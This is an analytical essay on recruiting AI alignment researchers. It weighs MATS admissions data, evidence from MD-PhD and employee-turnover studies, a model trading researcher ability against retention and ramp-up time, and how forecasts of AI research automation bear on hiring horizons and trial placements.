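MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, predicted admission fairly well in the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. But the correlations between its scores and mentors' later ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14. MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

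Range restriction could shrink a real benefit, but it would not normally turn a positive correlation negative on its own. The way MATS combined different criteria could reverse the correlation. If a programme admits anyone whose marks for coding and research add up to at least 12, a fellow with 4 for coding must have at least 8 for research, while a fellow with 9 for coding may have only 3. The weak coders who get in are then mostly strong researchers, so coding looks useless or even harmful among fellows, although it helps everyone.

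Something similar may explain why fellows with higher coding scores received lower ratings for mission alignment, or how far they shared the programme's aims (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). MATS may have admitted weaker coders because they were unusually committed, or the best coders in the whole applicant pool may care less about safety. Nobody can tell which from the fellows alone, so an employer has good reason not to use the test to choose between applicants who are already strong, but no evidence that people who can't code will do well.

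For summer 2026, MATS scored applicants for empirical research on research skills (50%), technical skills (35%) and soft skills (15%). It multiplied the research part by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in an adjacent area and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. An applicant from a distant area who got 8 out of 10 for everything would therefore score 6.4, while one from within the field would score 8. MATS hasn't tested whether this discount is the right size. The 40% cut for distant experience happens to match the drop in the chance of a highly cited paper that Hill and colleagues' figures imply for scientists who switch to another broad field, but citation rates and reviewers' marks measure different things.

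The combined score had an AUC of 0.82 for selection among all applicants and 0.68 among finalists. Part of the drop comes from range restriction. The higher figure is also somewhat circular, because MATS used the score to decide who reached the final stage, and mentors could choose only from finalists. A single score is also a compromise between mentors who want different things. Those studying the inner workings of models put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skill, while those studying how to keep AI systems under control put more on software engineering and soft skills.

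About 390 finalists also took a test of research taste, the ability to judge which research is worth doing. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the first part of this test to the combined score raised the AUC by 0.051, the largest gain from any extra signal. The confidence interval, −0.002 to 0.104, just includes zero. Adding the coding test raised the AUC by only 0.011.

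MATS most wants to keep publication record as a signal of ability. In *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, MATS used several parts of the application to predict who would publish after the programme, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 in four cohorts. Reviewers' scores for past publications contributed most to the predictions in the two cohorts that had them. These AUCs are probably too high, because MATS tested its predictions on the same people it had used to make them. The smallest cohort had only 21 people, and in the ninth cohort only 13 of 87 fellows had published by the time of the analysis. A single paper was enough for a fellow to count as having published, and that paper could have reported their MATS project.

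### What mentors' ratings can tell an employer

Together, the application features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts. Even these modest figures overstate how well the application predicts ratings, because any set of predictors will match a small group partly by luck. Five useless predictors would explain about 9% of the variation among 57 people. The model for the seventh cohort appears to have had five predictors and the later ones nine. The standard correction reduces the three figures to roughly zero, 23% and 12%. MATS advises that reviewers can probably identify the weakest applicants, but that fine distinctions near the top are "largely guesswork".

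Range restriction also affects these figures, since every fellow had already passed a demanding selection. The rest of the variation may come from how well the fellow and mentor got on or whether the project worked, and an application could not reveal either.

Mentors rated fellows separately on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment, but the four ratings mostly rose and fell together. A single factor accounted for 60–69% of the variation in the ratings, according to MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*. MATS interprets this as a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every rating. A high rating for mission alignment may therefore mean only that the fellow did good work, so it is a poor substitute for finding out who stayed.

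MATS could check whether alumni who left the field had scored differently on their applications from those who stayed. It has matched 106 alumni survey responses to cohorts whose applications it still holds, but it used the responses only to describe what alumni were doing. If it traced 400 alumni and 80 had left the field, it would have enough people to distinguish an AUC of 0.6 from chance.

### Doctors who train as researchers

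The most comparable study of scientists does follow careers for long enough. In the United States, MD-PhD programmes train doctors to do research, and admissions committees want applicants who will still be doing it decades later. In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (JCI Insight, 2025), Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues tested whether committees could tell which applicants would. They used a survey of 4,659 alumni of 80 programmes and fuller records on 593 students from two medical schools.

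For the alumni, they used college grades, medical school entrance exam scores, the length of any gap between college and the programme, and personal characteristics such as age and sex. They fitted a model to 70% of the people and tested it on the other 30%, which avoids the inflated results of testing a model on the people used to build it. They repeated this twenty times and treated an AUC of 0.7 as the minimum for a useful prediction.

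The applicant measures did not usefully predict who would work somewhere that suited a research career, or which of those people would spend at least half their time on research. Comparing only the top and bottom fifths by grades or exam scores didn't help. These outcomes measure persistence in research as a whole, so someone who moved from cancer to malaria would still count as a success.

Taking a gap did not predict who would finish the programme or who would stay committed to a research career. This is a problem for anyone who judges commitment by what applicants are willing to sacrifice, because most who take a gap spend it in a full-time research job, which delays an already long training. Over 70% of programme directors thought a gap definitely or probably predicted who would finish, and 57% thought the same about long-term commitment to research. By the time of the study, more than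 three quarters of new students had taken a gap, compared with about half ten years before, perhaps because they thought committees expected it. But the alumni in the survey had started between 1965 and 2007, so this recent increase can't explain why gaps didn't predict what they went on to do.

At the two medical schools, Brass and colleagues also had the admissions committees' overall scores, which included interviewers' impressions of commitment. Adding these scores did not help predict which 70 of the 593 students would leave without earning both degrees. Neither the number of papers students published during their doctorates nor the prestige of the journals predicted who would later work somewhere that suited a research career, though only 255 graduates had finished all their training.

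These qualities may still matter. Everyone in the study had won a place, and the alumni had all graduated, so range restriction must have hidden some of the differences. About 80% of the alumni worked in places that suited a research career, which suggests that the committees had chosen well or that the training had kept people interested. But the committees couldn't tell the likely stayers from the likely leavers among the people they had admitted.

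### Predicting performance in ordinary jobs

Psychologists have studied hiring in ordinary jobs for a century and have far more data. They summarise a selection method by its correlation with later job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, found that earlier reviews had overstated these correlations, typically by 0.10 to 0.20, because they overcorrected for range restriction. Reviewers had measured the restriction in studies of applicants, where it can be severe, and applied the same large correction to studies of existing employees, where it is usually small and which made up about 80% of the total.

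The revised figures in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measure performance, not whether people stay.

| Selection method | Earlier correlation with performance | Revised correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 16% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 11% |
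| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 10% |
| Vocational interests | 0.10 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 4% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | Under 1% |

*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenges the advice to leave studies of existing employees uncorrected. If it is right, some of the revised correlations are too low. These correlations are also averages, and results vary a lot between workplaces. The correlation for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, could easily be below 0.2 in one organisation and above 0.6 in another.

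The best methods resemble the job. An alignment group could pay applicants to spend a few days on a small research problem, or ask all of them how they had handled a failed experiment. These methods are harder to use fairly when one applicant is an outsider. Sackett and colleagues point out that work samples and knowledge tests don't suit jobs in which people learn the necessary skills after they start. A test on the alignment literature would favour an applicant with two years in the field, even if the outsider could overtake them within six months. A problem that requires no specialist knowledge would be fairer.

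### Predicting who quits

The best evidence that treats performance and leaving as separate outcomes concerns vocational interests, which are preferences for activities such as investigating or building things. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2011), in *Are you interested?*, combined 141 samples of employees. Interests had an average correlation of 0.14 with job performance and −0.15 with actually leaving. Scales designed for a particular job correlated more strongly with performance (0.23) than scales measuring a single broad interest (0.10).

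A correlation of −0.15 is easier to judge as a number of people. Suppose 20 of every hundred recruits leave within some period. Counting a leaver as 1 and a stayer as 0 gives a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. Recruits whose interest is one standard deviation higher then have a probability of leaving that is 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 lower, which is six fewer leavers per hundred. A group that hired a hundred people from the more interested half of its applicants would expect to lose about 15 of them, compared with about 25 from the less interested half. The signal is weak and has an AUC of only about 0.61, but it can still be worth having when a group hires many people, though a group that hires one person a year would hardly notice the difference.

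Interest in the work is also different from concern about AI risk. Someone may worry a lot about AI and still dislike debugging training runs. An employer can ask about interest by offering applicants a choice of real tasks, without suggesting which answer sounds more committed.

Previous experience was a much worse predictor. Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, found that it had a correlation of 0.06 with performance and 0.00 with leaving, the latter based on 32 samples and 11,676 workers. Experience in a relevant job or occupation was also only weakly related to these outcomes. These results can be consistent with the falling exit rates in publication records, because experienced workers can leave an employer for a rival and continue doing the same work. Two years in alignment may therefore be a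 good sign that someone will stay in the field without indicating that they will stay with the group that hires them.

Small details of an application can sometimes predict quitting better than experience does. In *Predicting Voluntary Turnover from Job Applicant Biodata and Other Applicant Information*, Breaugh (2014) studied a call centre and found that quitting was related to whether applicants had applied before, already had a job, were referred by an employee, and submitted optional information about themselves. Previous applications and referrals were also related to performance ratings, but submitting optional information was not. Filling in an optional form takes some effort, which may show how much someone wants the job without showing how good they are at it.

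Other employers have found more overlap. Barrick and Zimmerman (2009), in *Hiring for retention and performance*, examined how well facts known before hiring predict both voluntary turnover and performance. Filene's *Predicting employee turnover and performance* reports that in four American credit unions, nine of ten items from application forms and inexpensive tests predicted voluntary, avoidable departures, and six predicted performance. But clerks and call-centre workers do very different work from research scientists, and a signal that works in a job with high turnover may not work among people who have spent ten years preparing for a career.

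Schoolteachers are a somewhat closer comparison, because researchers can distinguish teachers who change schools from those who give up teaching. Goldhaber and Grout (2024), in *How Predictive of Teacher Retention Are Ratings of Applicants from Professional References?*, followed 1,124 newly placed teachers in Washington state whose referees had filled in a short rating form. After a year, 68% were still in the same school, 78% in the same district and 86% teaching in the state's public schools. Teachers rated one standard deviation higher were 3.2 percentage points more likely to stay at their school, but there was no reliable difference in whether they stayed in the district or in the state's public schools.

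The ratings predicted staying much better among applicants with the same referee. The difference rose to 8.5 more teachers per hundred staying at the school, 5.6 in the district and 5.2 in the state. Some referees call nearly everyone outstanding, so their praise means little until you know whom else they have praised. These estimates are less certain because only 442 of the 2,569 referees had rated at least two of the teachers. In alignment, a few dozen mentors recommend a large share of the applicants, so employers could often make such comparisons. They could also ask a mentor which of two former fellows is more likely to be working on the problem in three years.

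Attitude questionnaires have a worse record. Goldhaber and Grout describe a study of TeacherFit, a commercial survey of applicants' beliefs, habits and personality. Teachers who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.4 percentage points less likely to stay at their school. This doesn't show that good attitudes make teachers leave, but an employer that writes its own commitment questionnaire should check whether its scores predict staying before relying on them.

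How long people stayed in earlier jobs is a better guide. In *Using Machine Learning to Translate Applicant Work History into Predictors of Performance*, Sajjadiani, Sojourner and colleagues (2019) analysed 16,071 applications to the Minneapolis public schools. According to Goldhaber and Grout's summary, hires who had stayed one standard deviation longer in past jobs had an 11% lower rate of voluntary departure. Those chosen by predicted retention stayed about three and a half years longer than those the model would have rejected. They did slightly more to raise pupils' test scores, but classroom observers and pupils rated them lower.

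### Ranking the signals

The table ranks signals by how strong the evidence is that they predict staying, and separately lists what they predict about later work. Where possible, it gives how many fewer recruits per hundred leave when a signal is one standard deviation higher, assuming about 20 would otherwise leave.

| Signal | Evidence about staying | Evidence about work |
|---|---|---|
| Several years of continuous research in the field | Exit rates fall steeply with time spent publishing | Continuous publishers write most highly cited papers |
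| Interest in the daily work | About 6 fewer leavers | Correlation of 0.14 to 0.24 with performance |
| Ratings from a referee who has rated other applicants | 5 to 9 fewer leavers, among teachers only | Referees' ratings predict teaching performance |
| Long stays in earlier jobs | About 2 fewer leavers, among teachers only | Slightly better teaching on some measures |
| Applying again after a rejection | Related to quitting in one call centre | MATS mentors chose more of them |
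| Agreement about AI risks | Untested | Predicts selection by mentors |
| Referee at a safety organisation | Untested | Predicts selection, but adds nothing to reviewers' scores |
| Number of safety activities | Untested | Barely predicts selection |
| Coding test | Untested | Predicts selection but not mentors' ratings |
| Publication record on any topic | Did not predict research careers among MD-PhD graduates | Predicts later publication |
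| Grades and entrance exams | Did not predict research careers among MD-PhD graduates | Did not predict publication by MD-PhD students |

Continuous research in the field comes first in the table because it is the only signal with millions of records of scientists, though most of those records track publishing in general rather than work on one subject. It differs from the years of involvement that MATS asked about, which can include long inactive periods. By definition, an outsider has no continuous research in the field.

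The next three signals are available for outsiders too. Suppose a physicist spent six years on one hard problem, their former supervisor rates them above other students for persistence, and they enjoy a trial week of alignment work. An employer then has better evidence that the physicist will stay than it would have for an applicant who has completed four introductory courses. Each of these signals is weak, and the physicist's long stay in physics may also mean they will want to return to it. An employer can reduce that doubt by asking what they would do if they were offered a permanent post in physics.

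## How ability, staying and time trade off in a hiring decision

A group choosing between the outsider and the applicant with two years in alignment has to weigh how much each would get done in a year against how many years each would stay. A formula can show which inputs matter most, but it can't settle the choice because nobody knows their true values.

### Expected contribution

Let *a* be the amount of useful research a person produces in a year once they are up to speed, and *r* their ramp-up time in years. The horizon, *T*, is the number of years over which the group counts their work. The exit rate, *h*, compounds continuously, so the chance that someone is still in the field after *t* years is *e*^(−*ht*). An *h* of 0.1 means a 9.5% chance of leaving within a year, and an *h* of 0.3 means a 26% chance.

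The person produces nothing useful before *r*, and nothing that counts after *T*. At any moment in between, their expected output is *a* multiplied by the chance that they are still there. Adding this up from *r* to *T* gives

expected contribution = *a*(*e*^(−*hr*) − *e*^(−*hT*))/*h*.

With no horizon, the person would have *e*^(−*hr*)/*h* productive years on average. The second term takes off the years that fall beyond the horizon.

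This illustration assumes an exit rate of 0.1 for the committed recruit, which is close to what MATS's retention figures imply, and 0.3 for the able newcomer, which is a guess. If neither needs ramp-up time, the committed recruit can expect 6.3 productive years out of ten and the newcomer 3.2, so the newcomer must be about twice as productive to contribute as much. The table gives this break-even factor for other horizons and ramp-up times.

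| Horizon | No ramp-up | Three months (committed) and one year (newcomer) | Half those ramp-up times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 | Newcomer produces nothing | 2.1 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 years | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 10 years | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

Hiring for ability keeps little of its advantage over a two-year horizon if the newcomer needs a year to become useful, because half of that time goes to learning. The first column does support the argument, which people sometimes make, that a short horizon favours ability because a departure in year five doesn't matter if only the first two years count. With these ramp-up times, the newcomer's prospects are best over about four years, which is long enough to make up for the time spent learning and short enough to limit the losses from leaving.

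A better estimate of the newcomer's exit rate would matter most over a long horizon. If the rate were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the factor in the middle column would fall from 2.6 to 1.8 over ten years, but only from 2.4 to 2.1 over two years. A group that cares mainly about the next two years should therefore focus on finding out how fast an applicant learns.

The factors apply to output in alignment, and scientists lose some of their advantage when they move there from another field. If the pivot penalty cut a scientist's output by 40%, as it seems to cut the chance of a highly cited paper, they would need to have been about 4.4 times as productive in their old field to be 2.6 times as productive in alignment. Such scientists exist, but an employer would have to recognise them.

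The formula also treats the post as empty after its holder leaves. If the group can immediately hire a similar replacement, it loses only the ramp-up time. Over the long run, each post is then productive for a share *e*^(−*hr*) of the time. That is 97.5% for a series of committed recruits and 74% for a series of newcomers, so the break-even factor falls to 1.3, or to 1.4 if each vacancy lasts six months. Staying therefore matters much less to an employer with many good applicants than to one that can't fill its posts. The field gains less from quick replacement than the employer does, since the new hire may come from another alignment group.

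### What people do after they leave

Someone who leaves alignment may go on to help or harm it. Let *c* be the yearly value of what they do next, as a fraction of their output in alignment, compared with what would have happened if the group had never hired them. It is positive for a researcher who moves into government and writes good safety rules, and negative for one who uses what they learned to speed up capabilities work. For an engineer who would have done the same capabilities work anyway, it is close to zero. The expected time between leaving and the horizon is *T* − (1 − *e*^(−*hT*))/*h*, so the full formula is

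*a*[(*e*^(−*hr*) − *e*^(−*hT*))/*h* + *c*(*T* − (1 − *e*^(−*hT*))/*h*)].

Over ten years, the committed recruit spends an average of 3.7 years outside the field and the newcomer 6.8. With the longer ramp-up times and a *c* of −0.2 for both, the newcomer must be 5.7 times as productive as the committed recruit to make the same expected contribution, compared with 2.6 times when *c* is zero and 1.9 times when it is +0.2. If *c* is about −0.34 or lower, the newcomer's expected contribution is zero or negative however able they are, because the harm from their years outside the field also grows with their ability.

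These are large effects for a quantity that nobody has measured. They are smaller over two years, when a *c* of −0.2 raises the factor only from 2.4 to 2.8. An employer planning for the long term should therefore think at least as hard about where recruits would go next as about how likely they are to leave.

### How long the horizon is

A ten-year horizon would be modest in most sciences, but it may be too long in alignment. AI systems are starting to do AI research, and a human researcher's work could lose most of its value once these systems do it better.

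In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured AI systems by how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the systems complete half the time. This length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. It doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued for two years, 27 hours would become about 2,700, well over a year of full-time work.

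The trend may be a poor guide to alignment research, where answers are often hard to check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, which many alignment researchers do for a living. Its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. But they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, which is quick progress on the kind of judgement that was expected to keep people employed.

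Work inside AI companies is also messier than METR's tests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 times those in OpenAI's in-house data and 41 times those in Google's.

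A 33-fold gap amounts to only five doublings, or about eighteen months at METR's rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because task lengths inside OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If so, the delay could be many years. The growth rate on METR's own tests looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that would shift any date by only about four months.

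AI appears to be speeding up AI research already. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

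Forecasters who know all this still disagree. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked two of them about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself until it surpasses every human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of this happening before 2029 above 50%, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put it at around 20%. They differ mainly over whether AI systems could keep improving themselves quickly on a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too thin to be confident, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

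None of these dates is quite the horizon an employer needs. People might remain useful after AI systems can do the research, because somebody has to decide whether to trust the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, working under human supervision, and notes that people still choose the company's research priorities. But Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, hopes that AI systems will work out how to align their successors during an intelligence explosion (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). If they do, the most valuable human work may be what people finish before then.

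The disagreement matters less for hiring than it first appears. Suppose the horizon is two years if an intelligence explosion happens before 2029, and ten years otherwise. An employer should average the expected contributions in the two cases, and most of the expected work lies in the longer one. With no ramp-up, the newcomer must be about 1.7 times as productive if the chance of the short horizon is 50%, and 1.9 times if it is 20%. With ramp-up times of three months and a year, the newcomer must be about 2.6 times as productive at either probability.

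Someone who shares Kokotajlo's view might reply that a year of alignment research is worth far more if little time is left. Counting work in the short case as five times as valuable lowers his factor to 1.4 without ramp-up, but it is still about 2.5 with ramp-up. A forecast of imminent automation is thus a good reason to hire able people only if they can start immediately.

Planning for a short timeline also does harm if the timeline turns out to be long. In the discussion of *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, one person said that if AI is about to start improving itself rapidly, the field should perhaps accept long-term damage to its community in exchange for short-term gains, but should do so consciously. A group that hires brilliant people for two years without caring whether they stay could have few experienced researchers in 2032 to train others.

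### Whether AI tools shorten ramp-up

The same AI systems that may shorten the horizon might also shorten ramp-up. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) says that scientists entering an unfamiliar area must learn its vocabulary, its standards of evidence and what reviewers expect, and suggests that language models could help with the literature, terminology, code and methods. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) gives the example of a machine learning researcher curious about protein folding, who could ask AI agents to explain the biology, find the right papers and set up the usual measures of success. These arguments are plausible, but they are not measurements of how long newcomers take to ramp up.

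The direct evidence is mostly people's accounts of their own experience. In *Generative AI Expands the Intellectual Reach of Course Based Undergraduate Research Experiences* (2026), students doing research for a course said they asked AI to reword papers they couldn't follow and to help with unfamiliar computing tools. In *Entering a New Domain in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), a bioinformatics educator studied their own attempt to develop a game. The educator concedes that the literature doesn't yet establish that AI can revolutionise learning across disciplines, but adds that earlier findings may need retesting because models improve much faster than journals publish. Neither study shows how long an experienced scientist now needs to produce useful work in a new field.

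If AI halved both recruits' ramp-up times, the break-even factor over two years would fall from 2.4 to 1.6, a larger change than any plausible revision of the newcomer's exit rate would bring. But AI probably helps most with what a machine learning researcher entering alignment already knows, such as the code. The slow part is learning which questions are worth asking. One person who replied to *A proposed strategy* thought that people can pick up a shallow version of a different perspective alone, but that most need structured help to see the world that way. AI could also make slow learners harder to spot, because a newcomer can now produce a competent-looking experiment in the first week without understanding why it is worth running.

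An employer can measure ramp-up directly by recording how many weeks each recruit takes to propose an experiment that an experienced colleague thinks is worth running. It can then check whether later recruits take less time than earlier ones.

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* also predicts that researchers will be more likely to stay in research if AI lets them work on creative problems instead of fixing data-loading code. That may be true, but the prediction is about research in general, and capabilities researchers have the same tools.

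### Trying many people briefly

A third option, besides favouring commitment or ability, is to give many people a short trial, then keep those who stay and do good work. Applications predict mentors' ratings only weakly, so a group should learn things from seeing people work that it could not learn from their applications.

Suppose one newcomer in five is three times as productive as the rest, and mentors judge each person correctly 80% of the time. In a trial of ten people, two are exceptional. On average, the mentors rate 1.6 of these two highly, along with 1.6 of the other eight. If they keep the people they rate highly, only half of those kept are exceptional, but their average output is 2.0 times that of an ordinary newcomer, compared with 1.4 times for the whole group. The trial would be less useful if ratings depended heavily on the project or on how well fellow and mentor get on,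 because someone who does badly with one mentor might do well with another.

Trials can also improve retention. Suppose that half of 200 newcomers leave at a rate of 5% a year and the other half at 60%, and that nobody's attachment to the field changes.

| Year | Loyal half, at start | Restless half, at start | Overall exit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 32.5% |
| 2 | 95 | 40 | 21% |
| 3 | 90 | 16 | 13% |

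After the first year, sorting alone cuts the exit rate from 32.5% to about 21%, because loyal people make up 70% of those who remain. A year later they make up 85%.

If newcomers kept leaving at 32.5% a year and took a year to become useful, the average newcomer would have to be 3.6 times as productive as the committed recruit to match their output over ten years. If the exit rate falls as in the table, the factor is only 1.7, even though first-year losses are the same. Over the remaining nine years, a newcomer who has completed the first year needs to be only about 1.1 times as productive as a committed recruit with the same time in the post. A high early exit rate is therefore a reason to delay expensive commitments to newcomers, but not necessarily to avoid hiring them.

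Three months is too short for this kind of sorting. At the same yearly rates, 99 loyal people and 80 restless ones would remain, so the loyal share would rise only from 50% to 55%. The rise may be even smaller in a fellowship, because people who would leave for a better job can wait until the stipend ends. A short trial can show whether someone does good work, but what they do in the following year is better evidence of whether they will stay.

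### If attachment grows with time

Growing attachment could produce the same fall even if all 200 newcomers started out alike. The average newcomer's expected contribution would be the same in either case, but the value of a trial would differ.

If sorting explains the fall, the people who leave during a trial are mostly those who would have left anyway, and they leave before the group has given them a permanent post or years of training. Those who remain would have been loyal wherever they had spent the year. If growing attachment explains it, the group learns nothing from the trial about who is loyal, because everyone started out equally loyal. Many of those who left might have stayed if the group had helped them through the first year. Letting someone go after a year would also waste the attachment they had built.

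The terms of a trial may even prevent attachment from growing. A fellow who has to look for another job in the second month has little reason to learn a subject that won't be useful for three years. If attachment is what matters, two-year contracts for fewer people could retain more researchers than a series of short trials. Trials would still help a group see who is good at the work.

Both causes probably operate. A large programme could investigate them by randomly assigning equally promising newcomers to three-month or one-year places with the same mentors, then counting how many in each group were doing alignment research three years after they started. Similar numbers would suggest sorting. If more of the one-year group had stayed, the reason could be either attachment or the extra security, but either way the programme would know that longer contracts helped.

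### What trials cost

Mentoring is the largest demand on the field's resources. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, so it can't admit a thousand people and see who does well. If each fellow took four hours of a mentor's week for twelve weeks, 120 fellows would use 5,760 hours, or about three working years of experienced researchers' time. Mentors recover some of this time because fellows work on the mentors' projects. But in the earlier example, the group mentored about three people for every one it kept.

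Trials also burden the candidates. One person quoted in *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* did a four-month stint, then two rounds of MATS, then about a year of independent research, with eight and a half months of funding left. In any gap between grants, a company could offer this person a secure job on something else. A long series of trials also favours people with savings.

A trial that requires people to quit their jobs excludes many of the experienced scientists who, on the able-outsider view, are most worth recruiting. One commenter on *A proposed strategy* warned against removing such obstacles before understanding what they do, but they are a crude test of commitment. A physicist with two children and a mortgage may turn down a three-month fellowship that a recent graduate accepts for lack of other summer plans.

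The physicist might agree to spend one day a week on an alignment problem while keeping their job, particularly if their employer allowed it and the group paid for the time. Accepting wouldn't show much about their commitment, because they would give up little. Matching a three-month full-time trial would take more than a year at that pace, which is a serious delay if the horizon is two years. But a mentor would see how the physicist worked on a real problem, and whether they were still working on it a year later.
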